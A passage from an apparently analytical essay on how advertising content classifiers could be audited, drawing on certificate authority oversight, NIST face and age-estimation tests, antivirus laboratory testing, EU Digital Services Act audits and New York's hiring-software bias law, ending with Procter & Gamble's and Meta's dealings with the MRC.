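In June 2024, Google announced that Chrome would stop trusting new certificates from Entrust, another long-established authority. Google cited years of compliance failures and broken promises to improve, which Entrust's own public incident reports documented. Nobody had used Entrust's certificates for an attack like the one in Iran. Existing certificates kept working until they expired. Mozilla then made a similar decision, and Entrust later sold its public certificate business too.

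The gradual withdrawals address ENISA's concern, raised after DigiNotar, that some authorities might be too large to drop. Rejecting all of Symantec's certificates overnight would have broken many legitimate sites, and users might have blamed the browser. Browsers made their threat to drop Symantec believable by setting a distant cut-off date.

Certificate authorities pay their own auditors, just as websites paid TRUSTe, so who pays cannot explain why the authorities face stricter discipline than TRUSTe did. Browser makers can reject an authority's certificates even if the authority passed its audit, and they can check public certificate logs for evidence that does not come from the authority or its auditor. TRUSTe's seal was only an image on a page, so a client's site still loaded normally when TRUSTe skipped a review.

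### Who could refuse a classifier's ratings

Demand-side platforms are in the best position to do for classifiers what browsers do for certificates. They could refuse ratings from any vendor that lacked content-level accreditation or published no error rates, and large advertisers could refuse to buy from the same vendors. The MRC can only withdraw accreditation, and a vendor that loses it can go on selling.

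Ad platforms have a financial reason not to turn a vendor away, because they would lose their share of its fees. Google has a particular conflict of interest, because it runs a large buying platform and also sells the YouTube ads that vendors such as Zefr rate. It has a similar conflict with certificates, because it runs its own certificate authority and its Chrome browser judges that authority's competitors. But public logs and incident reports let outsiders check whether Chrome's decisions are reasonable, while an ad platform that dropped a vendor today would be acting largely on private evidence.

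The largest vendors may also be too big to drop immediately. No service in the MRC's recent lists has content-level accreditation for articles on the open web, so a platform that required it now would have no ratings to offer for those articles. The platform could instead set a deadline a year or two ahead and apply the requirement first to the brand safety floor.

### A public log of ratings

Ad classifiers have no equivalent of Certificate Transparency. The closest substitute is the ratings that researchers can capture on sites that choose to load them. The MRC publishes its accreditation letters, which show what it has approved but not how a vendor rated any page.

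In a comparable system, a vendor would log each page's address, its rating in each category, the time and a fingerprint of the content analysed. The newspaper that reported the station bombing could monitor the log for its own address, as a bank does with certificate logs, and see within minutes that a vendor had rated the article high risk for terrorism. Researchers could measure how often vendors disagree, using far more articles than Smith and colleagues had.

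One difficulty is that a newspaper and a vendor can honestly disagree about a rating, whereas a bank knows whether it requested a certificate. Publishers would also look mainly for wrongly blocked pages. The owner of a violent site that a classifier had passed would have no reason to report the mistake, so advertisers or paid auditors would have to search for unsafe content that the classifier missed.

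Vendors would object that a public log would give away the ratings they sell. They could avoid this by logging only a fingerprint of each rating, calculated from the page's address, the rating and a long random number. Without the random number, anyone could work out the rating by trying the few possible ones until a fingerprint matched. The vendor would give the rating and the number to the site's verified owner or to an auditor, who could recalculate the fingerprint and confirm that the vendor had not changed the rating since logging it.

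This version would be less useful to researchers but would greatly help auditors. An auditor could draw 1,000 entries at random from last month's log and require the vendor to reveal them, and the vendor could not quietly correct its mistakes first. The auditor would still need a saved copy of each page to judge whether its rating was right.

A vendor might also leave embarrassing ratings out of the log. Browsers solved this problem for certificates by refusing any without a receipt showing they had been logged, and buying platforms could refuse ratings without receipts too. They would probably have to check the receipts when they load a vendor's data, because there would be no time during an auction.

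## Tests on hidden samples: face recognition, age estimation and antivirus software

A public log would record how a vendor rated a page, but somebody would still have to judge whether the rating was right. Outside testers regularly check the accuracy of face recognition, age estimation and antivirus software. They run each company's software on samples the company has not seen, count the mistakes and publish the results under the company's name.

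### How NIST tests face recognition

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Department of Commerce, runs the best-known tests of face recognition. In one-to-one tests, the software decides whether two photos show the same person, as a border gate does when it compares a traveller with their passport photo. In one-to-many tests, it searches a database for a person.

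To take part, a developer signs an agreement and adapts its software to NIST's programming interface. It then runs a validation package and sends NIST an encrypted, compiled copy of the software. NIST uses the validation package to make sure that the software gives the same output on its own computers as on the developer's. Participation is free and open to developers worldwide, but NIST's *Face Technology Evaluations* (2016) limits each developer to one submission every four months in each main test.

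NIST runs the software on unreleased photos from visa applications, border crossings and police records. *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026) lists "black box" and "IP-protecting" among the tests' features, so vendors can keep their methods secret while NIST publishes their error rates. Developers also can't correct their software during a test, because NIST already has the copy it is testing.

NIST does not certify products, but its test results affect sales. For many contracts, vendors are expected or explicitly required to take part in the tests, according to Biometric Update's *What are NIST evaluation tests for facial recognition algorithms*. Vendors also advertise good results, as IDEMIA Public Security (2026) did in August after the latest one-to-many test.

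Repeated rounds of testing have also shown that face recognition has improved. Searches failed to find the right person 5% of the time in 2010 and 4% in 2014, and NIST later measured a failure rate of 0.2%.

### Gaps between demographic groups

The most influential of these tests is NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019), which ran 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people. It measured false positives, in which the software matches two different people, and false negatives, in which it fails to match two photos of the same person.

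False positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while false negative rates usually differed by a factor of less than three. On good-quality photos, false positives were most common among West African, East African and East Asian people and least common among Eastern Europeans. However, a number of algorithms developed in China had low false positive rates for East Asian faces.

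Grother and colleagues complained that most reports on demographic differences covered only false negatives and so would have missed the larger problem, false positives. YouTube's published error rate similarly leaves out wrongly blocked videos.

They also measured every group at the same threshold. The software gives each pair of photos a similarity score and declares a match if the score reaches the threshold. A system in use normally has one threshold for everybody, so a study that adjusts it for each group hides the differences that people would experience. An auditor of content classifiers should likewise compare groups of publishers at the threshold advertisers use.

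Later rounds still show large gaps between demographic groups. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* examines NIST's results from March 2025. The top algorithm's false positive rate was 358 times as high for West African women over 65 (about one in 50) as for Eastern European men aged 35 to 50 (about one in 15,000). The averages for the top ten algorithms were less extreme.

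| Groups compared | Ratio of false positive rates |
|---|---|
| West Africans to Eastern Europeans | 23 |
| Women to men | 4.6 |
| People over 65 to people aged 20 to 35 | 2.9 |

The ratios for small groups are uncertain, because dividing one noisy estimate by another adds to the noise. Some countries' photos may also have more labelling errors. The chief scientist of a leading face recognition company told the federation that the gap between racial groups in practice was only about 1.5 times, though he has an interest in the gap appearing small.

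Some face recognition developers have narrowed their demographic gaps since 2018, while others' gaps have widened. *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, 2026) reports that the gaps remained in September 2026.

The choice of test data can also create a gap in error rates between groups. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, updated in December 2025, highlights one algorithm that raised about 200 times as many false alarms for East Asian women as for Eastern European women. Another algorithm's false alarm rate for any group was at most three times its rate for Eastern European women. The database the algorithms searched held about 3.4 times as many East Asian women as Eastern European women, which gave the software more chances to falsely match East Asian women. This imbalance could explain only a small part of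 the first algorithm's gap but perhaps all of the second's.

### What the face tests leave out

NIST does not test finished commercial products, and most of its photos are better than those from a shop's security camera. The best algorithm for matching mugshots missed about one match in 500 in March 2026. It missed about one in 30 on photos taken at a kiosk, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Grother and colleagues therefore advise system owners to measure accuracy on the images their own systems handle.

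The tests are also voluntary, so a company that expects to do badly can stay out. They have been interrupted at times, and Biometric Update's *NIST face, iris biometric tests on hold for system upgrade* reported one such pause in 2025. A lapse in federal funding at one point stopped most updates to NIST's website.

### Age estimation, where the ranking depends on the use

Since 2023 NIST has run a similar test of software that estimates a person's age from a photo. Its first study of the subject, in 2014, found that the best algorithm was wrong by 4.3 years on average. By April 2025 the test covered 22 algorithms from 16 developers. Hanaoka (2025), in *FATE*, reported average errors for people aged 14 to 30 ranging from 1.8 years for Eastern European men to 3.3 years for East African women.

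A shop cannot tell from the average error how many children would get past the check. Many British shops follow a policy called Challenge 25, under which staff ask for identification from anyone who looks under 25, although the legal age for buying alcohol is 18. Suppose two algorithms each judge ten 17-year-olds. The first estimates that all ten are 20. The second gets seven exactly right and puts the other three at 27. Both have an average error of three years, but under Challenge 25 the first would stop all ten and the second would let three through.

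NIST therefore also reports how often software wrongly passes people who are under age. In the May 2026 round, Dermalog had the lowest such rate for Challenge 25, at 1.7% plus or minus 1 percentage point, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*. With that margin, a competitor measured at 2% might have a lower true rate.

In NIST's age estimation tests, different companies lead on different measures. Singal (2026), in *NIST age estimation results show why the best algorithm depends*, reports that the rankings change with the age threshold, the weight given to each age, the demographic group and the image resolution. A single ranking of content classifiers would have the same problem, because a brewer and a toy company care about different mistakes.

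Hanaoka also lists what the test does not cover, including whether the person in front of the camera is live and what happens when the estimate is inconclusive. A child could pass an age check by holding up a photo of an adult, even if the algorithm estimates ages perfectly.

### Certificates for age checks, and Australia's trial

Certification can cover more of the system. ISO/IEC 27566, an international standard for age assurance (checking or estimating someone's age), deals with privacy, security and acceptability to users as well as performance. Its first part sets out a framework but leaves regulators and businesses to decide how accurate a check must be. A certificate under it is therefore useful evidence about the whole system, but a buyer would still need the error rates.

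In Britain, the Age Check Certification Scheme (ACCS) tests and certifies age checks, and is approved to do so by the national accreditation body. The communications regulator, Ofcom, requires pornography sites to use "highly effective" checks. It considers whether a check is technically accurate, robust, reliable and fair, but sets no minimum accuracy. This lets the rules keep up with the technology, but the providers of two checks with quite different error rates could both claim to qualify.

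People can also mistake a test for a certificate. After the first results from NIST's current programme came out in 2024, Biometric Update ran the headline *Biometric age estimation graduates with high marks from NIST, ACCS*. NIST had set no pass mark, and Hanaoka said in NIST's announcement that there was "room for improvement across the board".

Australia commissioned a trial of age assurance before it barred children under 16 from holding accounts on major social media platforms in December 2025. ACCS ran the trial and concluded that age checks could be private, efficient and effective. In the final report, ACCS also acknowledged that the checks were less accurate near age limits and for some groups, and warned that some providers were preparing to keep more personal data than they needed.

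Critics argued that the headline conclusion was too favourable. It was about whether the technology could work, but a parent or a platform would want to know how many 15-year-olds it passes and how many 16-year-olds it turns away. Software with an average error of one or two years will often misjudge both groups. ACCS also sells certification to the industry it was evaluating, so it had some reason to avoid finding that the technology was not ready. That does not show the trial was biased, but a tester that did not sell certification would have been a better choice.

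### How antivirus laboratories count false alarms

The task of antivirus software is closer to that of a content classifier, because it must stop malicious files without blocking the far larger number of harmless ones. Detection rate alone is not enough to judge it, since a program that blocked every file would have a perfect rate.

Independent laboratories test antivirus software for both missed malware and false alarms. AV-Comparatives, an Austrian laboratory, tests products on malicious samples and on a separate collection of clean files. A product with too many false alarms gets a lower award even if it detects nearly all the malware. The laboratory also names programs that each product wrongly flagged and indicates how widely people use them. AV-TEST, a German laboratory, scores protection, performance and usability separately, and counts false alarms under usability.

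A comparable report on content classifiers would show how often each vendor missed unsafe content and how often it wrongly blocked content. It could also name some of the wrongly blocked articles. Publishers could then see which vendors were costing them money, and advertisers could see what they were failing to reach.

Malware changes quickly, so testers can't rely on old files alone. In AV-Comparatives' test of protection against live threats, identical computers, each running a different antivirus product, visit the same malicious link at the same time. Otherwise, a product tested in the afternoon might benefit from an update that a competitor tested that morning had not yet received.

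### Rules for testers, and why NSS Labs sued

Vendors have long complained that some tests are unfair. In 2017 the security company CrowdStrike tried and failed to get a court to stop NSS Labs, an American testing company, from publishing a test of CrowdStrike's product. The two settled in 2019, and NSS Labs retracted the result and acknowledged that its testing was incomplete and that it had not properly configured the product.

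Vendors and testers set up the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO) in 2008 to reduce such disputes. Its testing standard, adopted in 2018, requires testers to notify vendors, publish a test plan and give vendors a chance to comment. Participating vendors can check how the tester has configured their products and can dispute results. These rules might have revealed the problem with the CrowdStrike test before publication.

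NSS Labs sued AMTSO, CrowdStrike, Symantec and ESET in September 2018. It alleged that the three vendors had used AMTSO to organise a boycott of testers that did not follow its standard, and had used their licence terms to stop people from testing products without permission. AMTSO replied that its standard was voluntary. NSS Labs dropped the case in December 2019, so no court decided whether there had been a boycott.

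Both sides had valid concerns. A tester that sets up a product wrongly can mislead buyers, and the vendor is often the first to notice. But if vendors can refuse to deal with any tester whose rules they dislike, testers will hesitate to publish bad results. For content classifiers, vendors could reasonably check the settings before a test and dispute labels afterwards, as long as they couldn't see the test pages in advance or block publication.

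### Where the comparison breaks down

The identity labels used to score face recognition tests contain mistakes, even though two photos either show the same person or do not. Grother traces some apparent false matches in a database of 12 million mugshots to records that list one person under two identities. Others involve twins or siblings.

Antivirus testers have more borderline cases, including programs that show aggressive advertising or install unwanted extras. Vendors disagree about whether to block these programs, so laboratories generally try to keep them out of their main malware tests.

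The grey area is much larger for content, because whether a page is suitable depends on the advertiser. A hidden test would work best for the brand safety floor and for factual questions such as whether a video shows alcohol. The tester should publish how many pages it dropped because its raters could not agree. If it dropped 400 of 1,000, a vendor's score of 98% on the rest would be weak evidence of its accuracy on the pages that cause most disputes.

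Pages also change, unlike the photos in NIST's collection, so a vendor's stored rating may be for an earlier version. Running a fixed copy of the software, as NIST does, would therefore test only part of a content classifier. A tester could run a sealed copy of the model on saved pages and also query the live service. If the copy caught 95 of 100 violent pages and the live service caught only 70, the model could account for at most five of the 30 misses. The vendor would need to look for the cause of the rest in its crawler, its stored ratings or its lists of exceptions.

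### What tuning to the test would look like

The crudest way to cheat is to submit a different product from the one customers get. In 2015 AV-Comparatives, AV-TEST and a third tester, Virus Bulletin, found that the Chinese company Qihoo 360 had done this. The versions it sent for testing used a detection engine from another company, Bitdefender, but customers in its main markets got versions with that engine switched off by default. The testers withdrew the company's awards for that year.

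A classifier vendor could likewise submit a slower, more expensive model for testing than the one it runs in its live service. A tester could catch this by comparing the sealed copy's ratings with the live service's ratings on pages that have not changed. The tester should also make some queries through ordinary advertisers' accounts, in case the vendor recognises the tester's own.

Other kinds of tuning are harder to call cheating. If a test covered only English news, a vendor might neglect Portuguese video. If it counted only missed unsafe content, a vendor could improve its score by blocking more of everything. The remedy is to count safe content wrongly blocked as well, and to change the mix of pages between rounds while keeping some the same so that results remain comparable.

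Hidden samples make it much harder to train a model on the answers. The Federation of American Scientists considers it especially unlikely that developers have fitted their software to NIST's images, because the collection is large and private. Web pages are public, so a tester of advertising classifiers would have to hide which pages it had chosen and how its raters had labelled them. It could hide its choice of pages by mixing them into a much larger number of ordinary queries.

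Frequent submissions can leak information even if the samples stay secret. Suppose a vendor submits 100 versions of a classifier, each of which would catch 90% of all unsafe pages, and the test contains 1,000 unsafe pages. If the versions make their mistakes independently, the best score will be about 92.4% through luck alone. With three submissions a year, the most that NIST's four-month limit would allow, the best score would average about 90.8%.

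### Who could run the test, and who would pay

NIST has the right experience, but a government agency would be an awkward judge of which news is fit for advertising. It also has no collection of web pages comparable to its photo collection, and would have to get the pages from the companies that buy and sell ads. A university or an independent laboratory could run the test instead, with samples from several buying platforms so that no single platform controlled the mix.

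Antivirus vendors pay many of the fees that support their testers, which creates the same conflict of interest as in other audits. A common fund would be better. A levy of 0.1% on DoubleVerify's revenue from advertisers would have raised about $186,000 in the last quarter of 2025. Zefr's human reviewers cost roughly 65 cents a video. At that rate, three people could each judge the same 100,000 items for about $195,000. The laboratory would also need money for staff and computing, but other vendors could contribute.

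The laboratory could save money by screening out weak entries. In October 2026 NIST began requiring new entrants to its one-to-many test to reach a minimum accuracy in the one-to-one test first (Singal, 2026, *NIST sets new accuracy threshold for entry into 1:N face recognition evaluation*). The laboratory could likewise require content classifiers to pass a small test on obvious cases first. It should publish the name of any failing vendor that already sells its ratings, because that vendor's customers would need to know.

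Getting vendors to take part would be harder, since a vendor with a weak classifier would gain nothing by entering. The MRC could make the test a condition of content-level accreditation, and buying platforms could require it in their contracts with vendors. Those contracts should also let the laboratory test the live service without asking the vendor each time.

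## Audits required by law: large platforms in Europe and hiring software in New York

Vendors with weak classifiers can decline a voluntary test but not a legally required audit. Two laws have required software audits for long enough to show how companies and auditors respond. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) covers the largest online platforms and search engines, and New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that employers use to choose between job applicants.

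### What the Digital Services Act requires

The DSA regulates matters such as illegal content, users' complaints and the labelling of ads. Services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population, have extra duties once the European Commission, the EU's executive, designates them. Designated services include YouTube, Facebook, TikTok and Wikipedia. The Commission added ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*).

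Article 37, which Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)* reproduces, requires each of these services to undergo an independent audit at least once a year, at its own expense. The audit covers the service's duties under the DSA and any commitments it has made under the EU's codes of conduct. The platform hires its own auditor, whereas the MRC chooses the accounting firms that audit its vendors.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets out the audit method. For each duty, the auditor must reach one of three conclusions with reasonable assurance, the higher of accountants' two levels of assurance. "Positive" means the platform complied. "Positive with comments" means it complied, but the auditor recommends improvements or has remarks on the platform's own benchmarks. "Negative" means it did not comply.

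A negative conclusion on any one duty makes the overall opinion negative. If a platform had 50 duties and a 6% chance of failing each one independently, it would have a 95% chance of a negative overall opinion. The conclusions on individual duties are therefore much more informative.

The regulation provides much of what an auditor of content classifiers would want. The platform must give auditors access to its data, systems and premises, and may not interfere in their choice of samples. Auditors must justify the size of each sample and consider whether it represents groups such as children and minorities. They must also check for material errors in any figures the law requires the platform to publish.

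Two provisions leave more room for a lenient audit. Auditors base their criteria on information from the platform, including the benchmarks it uses to monitor itself. They have to test an algorithm only if they have "reasonable doubts" about compliance or consider a test necessary.

When a conclusion is not fully positive, the auditor recommends measures and a timetable. The platform must respond in an implementation report and can reject a recommendation if it gives reasons. The audit report must come out within three months of the audit, according to EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database.

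### The results so far

The first reports came out in late 2024. Three large accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, carried out 17 of the 19 audits, according to *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025). KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the first two rounds.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Services with a published audit | 19 | 23 |
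| Negative overall | 16 | 19 |
| Positive with comments overall | 1 | 1 |
| Positive overall | 0 | 1 |
| No overall opinion | 2 | 2 |
| Negative share of conclusions on single duties | 11% | 6% |

The overall figures for 2024 are calculated from KPMG's percentages. *From regulation to reality*, a *Compact* article published soon after the first round, counts 18 negative reports, probably because it includes the two services without an overall opinion.

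KPMG describes the trend as steady improvement, and platforms may well have complied better in the second year. The figures are weak evidence of this, because they appear to leave out duties on which the auditor reached no conclusion, and because four services were new to the audits in 2025. KPMG also audits some of the platforms.

The reports are hard to compare as well. KPMG had to infer the overall opinion for three services, and found that auditors did not consistently disclose how they had tested each duty. Wikipedia went from no negative conclusions in 2024 to the highest share of any service in 2025. However, its auditor gave one opinion for each article of the law, and KPMG applied that opinion to every duty within the article, so one failure could count several times.

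Scott and Jahangir (2026) wrote on 1 December, in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, that some documents from the 2026 round had yet to appear, and they gave no overall count of opinions. In one result already public, the consulting firm FTI rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row. Pornhub had refused to verify the age of all its visitors, arguing that this would push people towards less safe sites, and FTI rejected the argument. An audit can therefore produce a public finding against a paying client, but it cannot make the client change.

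### How auditors handled vague duties

Many of the DSA's duties depend on words such as "timely" or "frequently". Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, found that auditors seldom explained what these words required. In its audit of Facebook, EY copied the text of the law as its criteria and added Facebook's own definitions where they existed. Under its contract with Facebook's owner, Meta, EY would not give opinions on legal interpretation.

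Facebook defined "timely" handling of users' complaints as within 72 hours. That may be reasonable for a suspended account, but it would be too slow for a disputed ad rating, because a news article would have had most of its readers by then. A vendor that set the same limit would still pass its audit if the auditor accepted the vendor's definition.

Holznagel argues that auditors should interpret the law themselves, even if they sometimes disagree, because otherwise they assess whether a platform complies with its own reading of the law. But he sees a benefit in the publication of the platforms' benchmarks, because outsiders can now criticise them.

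The broadest duties require platforms to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as threats to fundamental rights or public debate. Albert found that auditors mostly checked whether a platform had documented its risk assessment and linked each risk to a countermeasure. A platform could pass this kind of process audit even if it had identified the wrong risks.

EY reached no conclusion on 14 provisions in its first audit of Facebook, and KPMG reached none on six for TikTok, because the Commission was investigating the platforms on those points and might have evidence that the auditors had not seen. An industry coalition that includes both firms had recommended this approach.

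The regulation does let an auditor withhold a conclusion if it explains why it could not reach reasonable assurance. But Holznagel points out that the DSA does not exempt duties under investigation, and that EY said Facebook had cooperated fully. I find his objection persuasive, since an investigation is a reason to examine a duty more closely. Albert reported that the Commission had not formally addressed the practice as of December 2025.

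FTI took a different approach in its first audit of X, reaching negative conclusions on systemic risk even though the Commission was already investigating X over the same issue. Among other gaps, X said it had separately assessed the risks from its use of data but did not produce the assessment. X declined to follow FTI's recommendations, citing the investigation and uncertainty about the law, and then hired another auditor, BDO. BDO belongs to the industry coalition and issued no conclusion on the duties under investigation.

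Changing auditors is legal, and some audit rules require it periodically. But X was able to replace an auditor that had made critical findings with one that did not comment on the same issues, which it could not have done if someone else had chosen the auditor.

### What the audits cover of automated moderation

The auditors also gave little assurance about the algorithms. EY wrote in its report on YouTube that it did not express "any form of assurance on the design, operation, and monitoring" of the platform's algorithmic systems. One reason it gave was that algorithms may not work as intended or precisely enough. KPMG's report on TikTok and Deloitte's on LinkedIn contain similar statements, according to Holznagel. An advertiser therefore can't treat a positive conclusion on YouTube's moderation duties as evidence that its classifiers are accurate.

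The DSA requires platforms to publish indicators of how accurate their automated moderation is. The largest platforms must break these down by the official languages of EU countries, which would reveal a tool that works in English but not in Portuguese. KPMG found that some platforms had not done so in the second round of audits. On the article that contains this requirement, auditors reached three negative conclusions and seven that were positive with comments.

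A published indicator is useful only if someone has checked it. *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) examined all 19 first-round reports and found significant problems in how auditors verified the platforms' transparency data.

### New York's bias audits

Local Law 144 requires a narrower audit. Since July 2023, it has barred employers in New York City from using an automated tool to make or substantially assist hiring or promotion decisions unless the tool has had an independent bias audit within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants who live in the city that they use the tool.

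The audit's main result is an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two. The ratio is the group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool selects 40% of men (200 of 500) and 30% of women (90 of 300), the impact ratio for women is 30/40, or 0.75. If the tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median.

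American employment lawyers often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.75 and keep using the tool.

The formula is much more definite than the DSA's duties, so two auditors with the same data should get the same answer. But it does not measure accuracy. A useless tool that selected applicants at random would have ratios close to 1.

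The choice of data can also change the result. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), an audit may leave out certain periods of historical data if the published summary discloses this. The rules also let the auditor decide how to access the algorithm and what evidence to collect. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, list data reliability among the law's problems. They work for Eticas.ai, a company that developed software for these audits.

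### Employers who decide whether the law applies

Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, tested how many employers followed the law. Student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 (4.6%) and notices to applicants from 13.

The other 373 employers may not have broken the law, because the city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human ones. Suppose two companies buy the same scoring software. One gives the score 60% of the weight in its decision, and the other gives it 30% and an interview 40%. Only the first needs an audit, and applicants can't tell which company that is.

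Employers in New York decide for themselves whether the law covers their hiring software, and they don't have to publish that decision. An employer that has posted no audit may not use such software, may use software the law doesn't cover, or may be breaking the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance" because a missing audit doesn't show whether the employer has complied.

Nearly all the audits they found reported impact ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been that even-handed, but an employer with a bad result could also have reduced the tool's formal weight in hiring decisions, or decided with its lawyers that the law did not apply, and published nothing. The posted audits are therefore a poor guide to hiring software in general.

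In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, judged New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had found one case of non-compliance among 32 companies. The Comptroller's staff found 17 potential cases, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a guide for employers. The department evidently missed a lot, although potential cases are not proven violations and one company can account for several.

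The Comptroller also found that the department handled complaints inconsistently, did little enforcement on its own initiative and reviewed bias audits inadequately, as Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The department accepted most of the recommendations. Complaints were always likely to produce few cases, because applicants often don't know that software has screened them.

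### Whether any law covers ad classifiers

No law in force in the EU or the United States appears to specifically require an audit of an advertising classifier. Local Law 144 covers only employment, and verification vendors such as DoubleVerify are not platforms with 45 million users.

The DSA indirectly covers some of the large platforms' own classifiers. Its definition of content moderation includes demonetisation, so its transparency duties can apply when YouTube stops a video from earning money because the video breaks the rules. They would not normally apply when an advertiser chooses to avoid a lawful video, as in most brand suitability decisions.

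The EU's *Code of Conduct on Disinformation* comes closer, asking platforms and ad verification companies to give recognised independent auditors fair access to their services and data. It lists the MRC's content-level accreditation and TAG's brand safety certification as examples of results to report. Providers of brand safety tools should be reasonably open about their processes and offer customers a way to appeal. Companies that rate whether sources persistently publish disinformation should let publishers reply before the ratings come out, a right that the newspaper in the bombing example does not have against its vendors.

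Since 1 July 2025, auditors have had to check whether the largest platforms keep the commitments they make under a voluntary code on disinformation. The 2026 reports should be the first to cover these commitments, according to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*. But an auditor could find, without judging a single video, that Google had given the MRC's accountants enough access to YouTube. The code also doesn't cover the other brand safety categories. DoubleVerify has signed it but isn't subject to the compulsory audits. IAS and Zefr were not among the 42 signatories listed in February 2025.

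This is unlikely to change soon. On 4 December 2026, the Commission opened an evaluation of the DSA that it aims to finish by November 2027. The announcement, *Commission seeks feedback on Digital Services Act*, lists codes of conduct among the provisions under review but does not mention the audits.

### What a compulsory audit of classifiers would need

If legislators required such audits, they would do better to prescribe measurements, as New York did, than to require "effective" classification and let vendors define that word. The obvious measurements are how often a classifier misses unsafe content and how often it blocks safe content.

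An auditor should, however, compare the rates of wrongful blocking rather than copy New York's ratio. Suppose a classifier passes 99% of acceptable pages on general news sites and 95% of those on sites for gay readers. The ratio of the pass rates is 0.96, which looks fine, but the classifier wrongly blocks advertising five times as often on the second group.

The law should also define which companies it covers using a criterion outsiders can check. If it covered only tools that "decide" where ads run, a vendor could argue that its ratings only inform the advertiser, who sets the threshold. A minimum number of ads measured per year would be harder to avoid, and DoubleVerify already publishes how many it measures each year. Auditors should have to reach a conclusion even when an investigation is pending.

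The reports would be comparable only if every auditor used the same categories and layout, tested vendors with overlapping products on the same pages, and counted unrated pages separately.

Finally, somebody has to act on the audit results. The Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide turnover, but by January 2026 it had concluded only three of the 15 investigations that KPMG counted, one with a fine and two with binding commitments. A regulator of classifiers would need staff who can query the tools and recheck a sample of ratings. Publishers seldom see their ratings, so the regulator could not rely on complaints, just as New York's department could not.

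## What advertisers and publishers can demand when they choose a classifier

No law requires a vendor to have its classifier audited, but an advertiser can refuse to pay for one that hasn't passed an audit. Procter & Gamble, one of the world's largest advertisers, set a similar condition for measurement in 2017. Advertising platforms complied slowly and only in part.

### Procter & Gamble's deadline

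In a speech to the IAB's annual meeting in January 2017, P&G's chief brand officer, Marc Pritchard, gave every media supplier until the end of the year to adopt MRC-accredited third-party measurement (*Procter & Gamble chief issues powerful media transparency rallying cry*). He promised to "vote with our dollars" by buying only from companies that complied. An executive at one large company had told him that P&G's competitors were spending billions with that company without such measurement.

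The platforms quickly agreed to audits. Facebook did so in February, according to AdExchanger's *Facebook Gets Its First MRC Accreditation, But There’s Still More To Go*, and P&G's Marc Pritchard welcomed a similar commitment in Google's *Building trust and increasing transparency with MRC-accredited measurement* (2017). MarTech's *P&G’s Marc Pritchard calls for timeline on digital ad measurement audits* reports that he then asked for completion dates. Facebook expected its audit to take up to 18 months, too long to meet P&G's deadline.

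By mid-2017, 40% to 50% of P&G's partners met its minimum standards, according to Digiday's *Procter & Gamble’s Marc Pritchard on getting partners to adopt industry standards* (2017). In December Pritchard said the changes were 80% complete, with MRC accreditation still unfinished. Facebook received its first accreditation in April 2018, which covered only its count of ads served. *New MRC accreditations and partners for Google and YouTube ads measurement* (Pahlavan, 2018) announced in September that YouTube's counts of video ads and viewable ads were fully accredited. In June 2019 Pritchard still described most major platforms as "well on their way" (The Drum, 2019), so P&G had apparently accepted progress toward its standards instead of full compliance.

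Suppliers met an easier demand much faster. P&G also wanted its partners to get certified by TAG, and *How to Be a 21st Century Brand* (Rothenberg, 2018) reports that the number of companies registered with TAG rose from 136 to 473 during 2017. The IAB contributed to the rise by making registration a condition of membership. Registering is much less work than opening a measurement system to accountants, so the rise is weak evidence of how suppliers would respond to a demand for error rates.

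P&G demanded accredited measurement of whether people saw its ads, but not of what the ads appeared beside. Google had only begun its brand safety audit by September 2018, and YouTube first won brand safety accreditation in 2021 (Frischman, 2025, *YouTube receives continued MRC brand safety accreditation*).

### Meta leaves the audits

A platform can also give up its accreditation if customers don't demand it. The Media Rating Council (MRC, 2022) first accredited Meta's brand safety controls for Facebook's in-stream video and Instant Articles, two years after Meta committed to an audit. In June 2025 it added the Facebook and Instagram feeds. Three months later Meta announced it would leave the annual brand safety audits, and the MRC revoked the accreditation, according to MediaPost's *Meta Loses MRC Accreditation For Instagram, Facebook Feeds* (2025).

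According to EMARKETER's *Meta withdraws from Media Rating Council brand safety audits*, a Meta spokesperson said the company's advertisers valued third-party verification. Arielle Garcia of the watchdog group Check My Ads suggested that Meta saw the accreditation as an unnecessary expense and perhaps a liability.

Sales figures give Meta's explanation some support. DoubleVerify launched a tool for avoiding unsuitable content on Meta's platforms in early 2025. By the end of the year, 68 large advertisers were using it, and it was bringing in about $8 million a year. These advertisers were paying for content ratings that the MRC had not accredited on Meta's platforms, which had just lost their own accreditation.

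Some advertisers may have accreditation clauses in private contracts, but there is little public evidence from 2025 or 2026 of a large buyer refusing to use a classifier that lacks content-level accreditation.

### How an agency got a standard written

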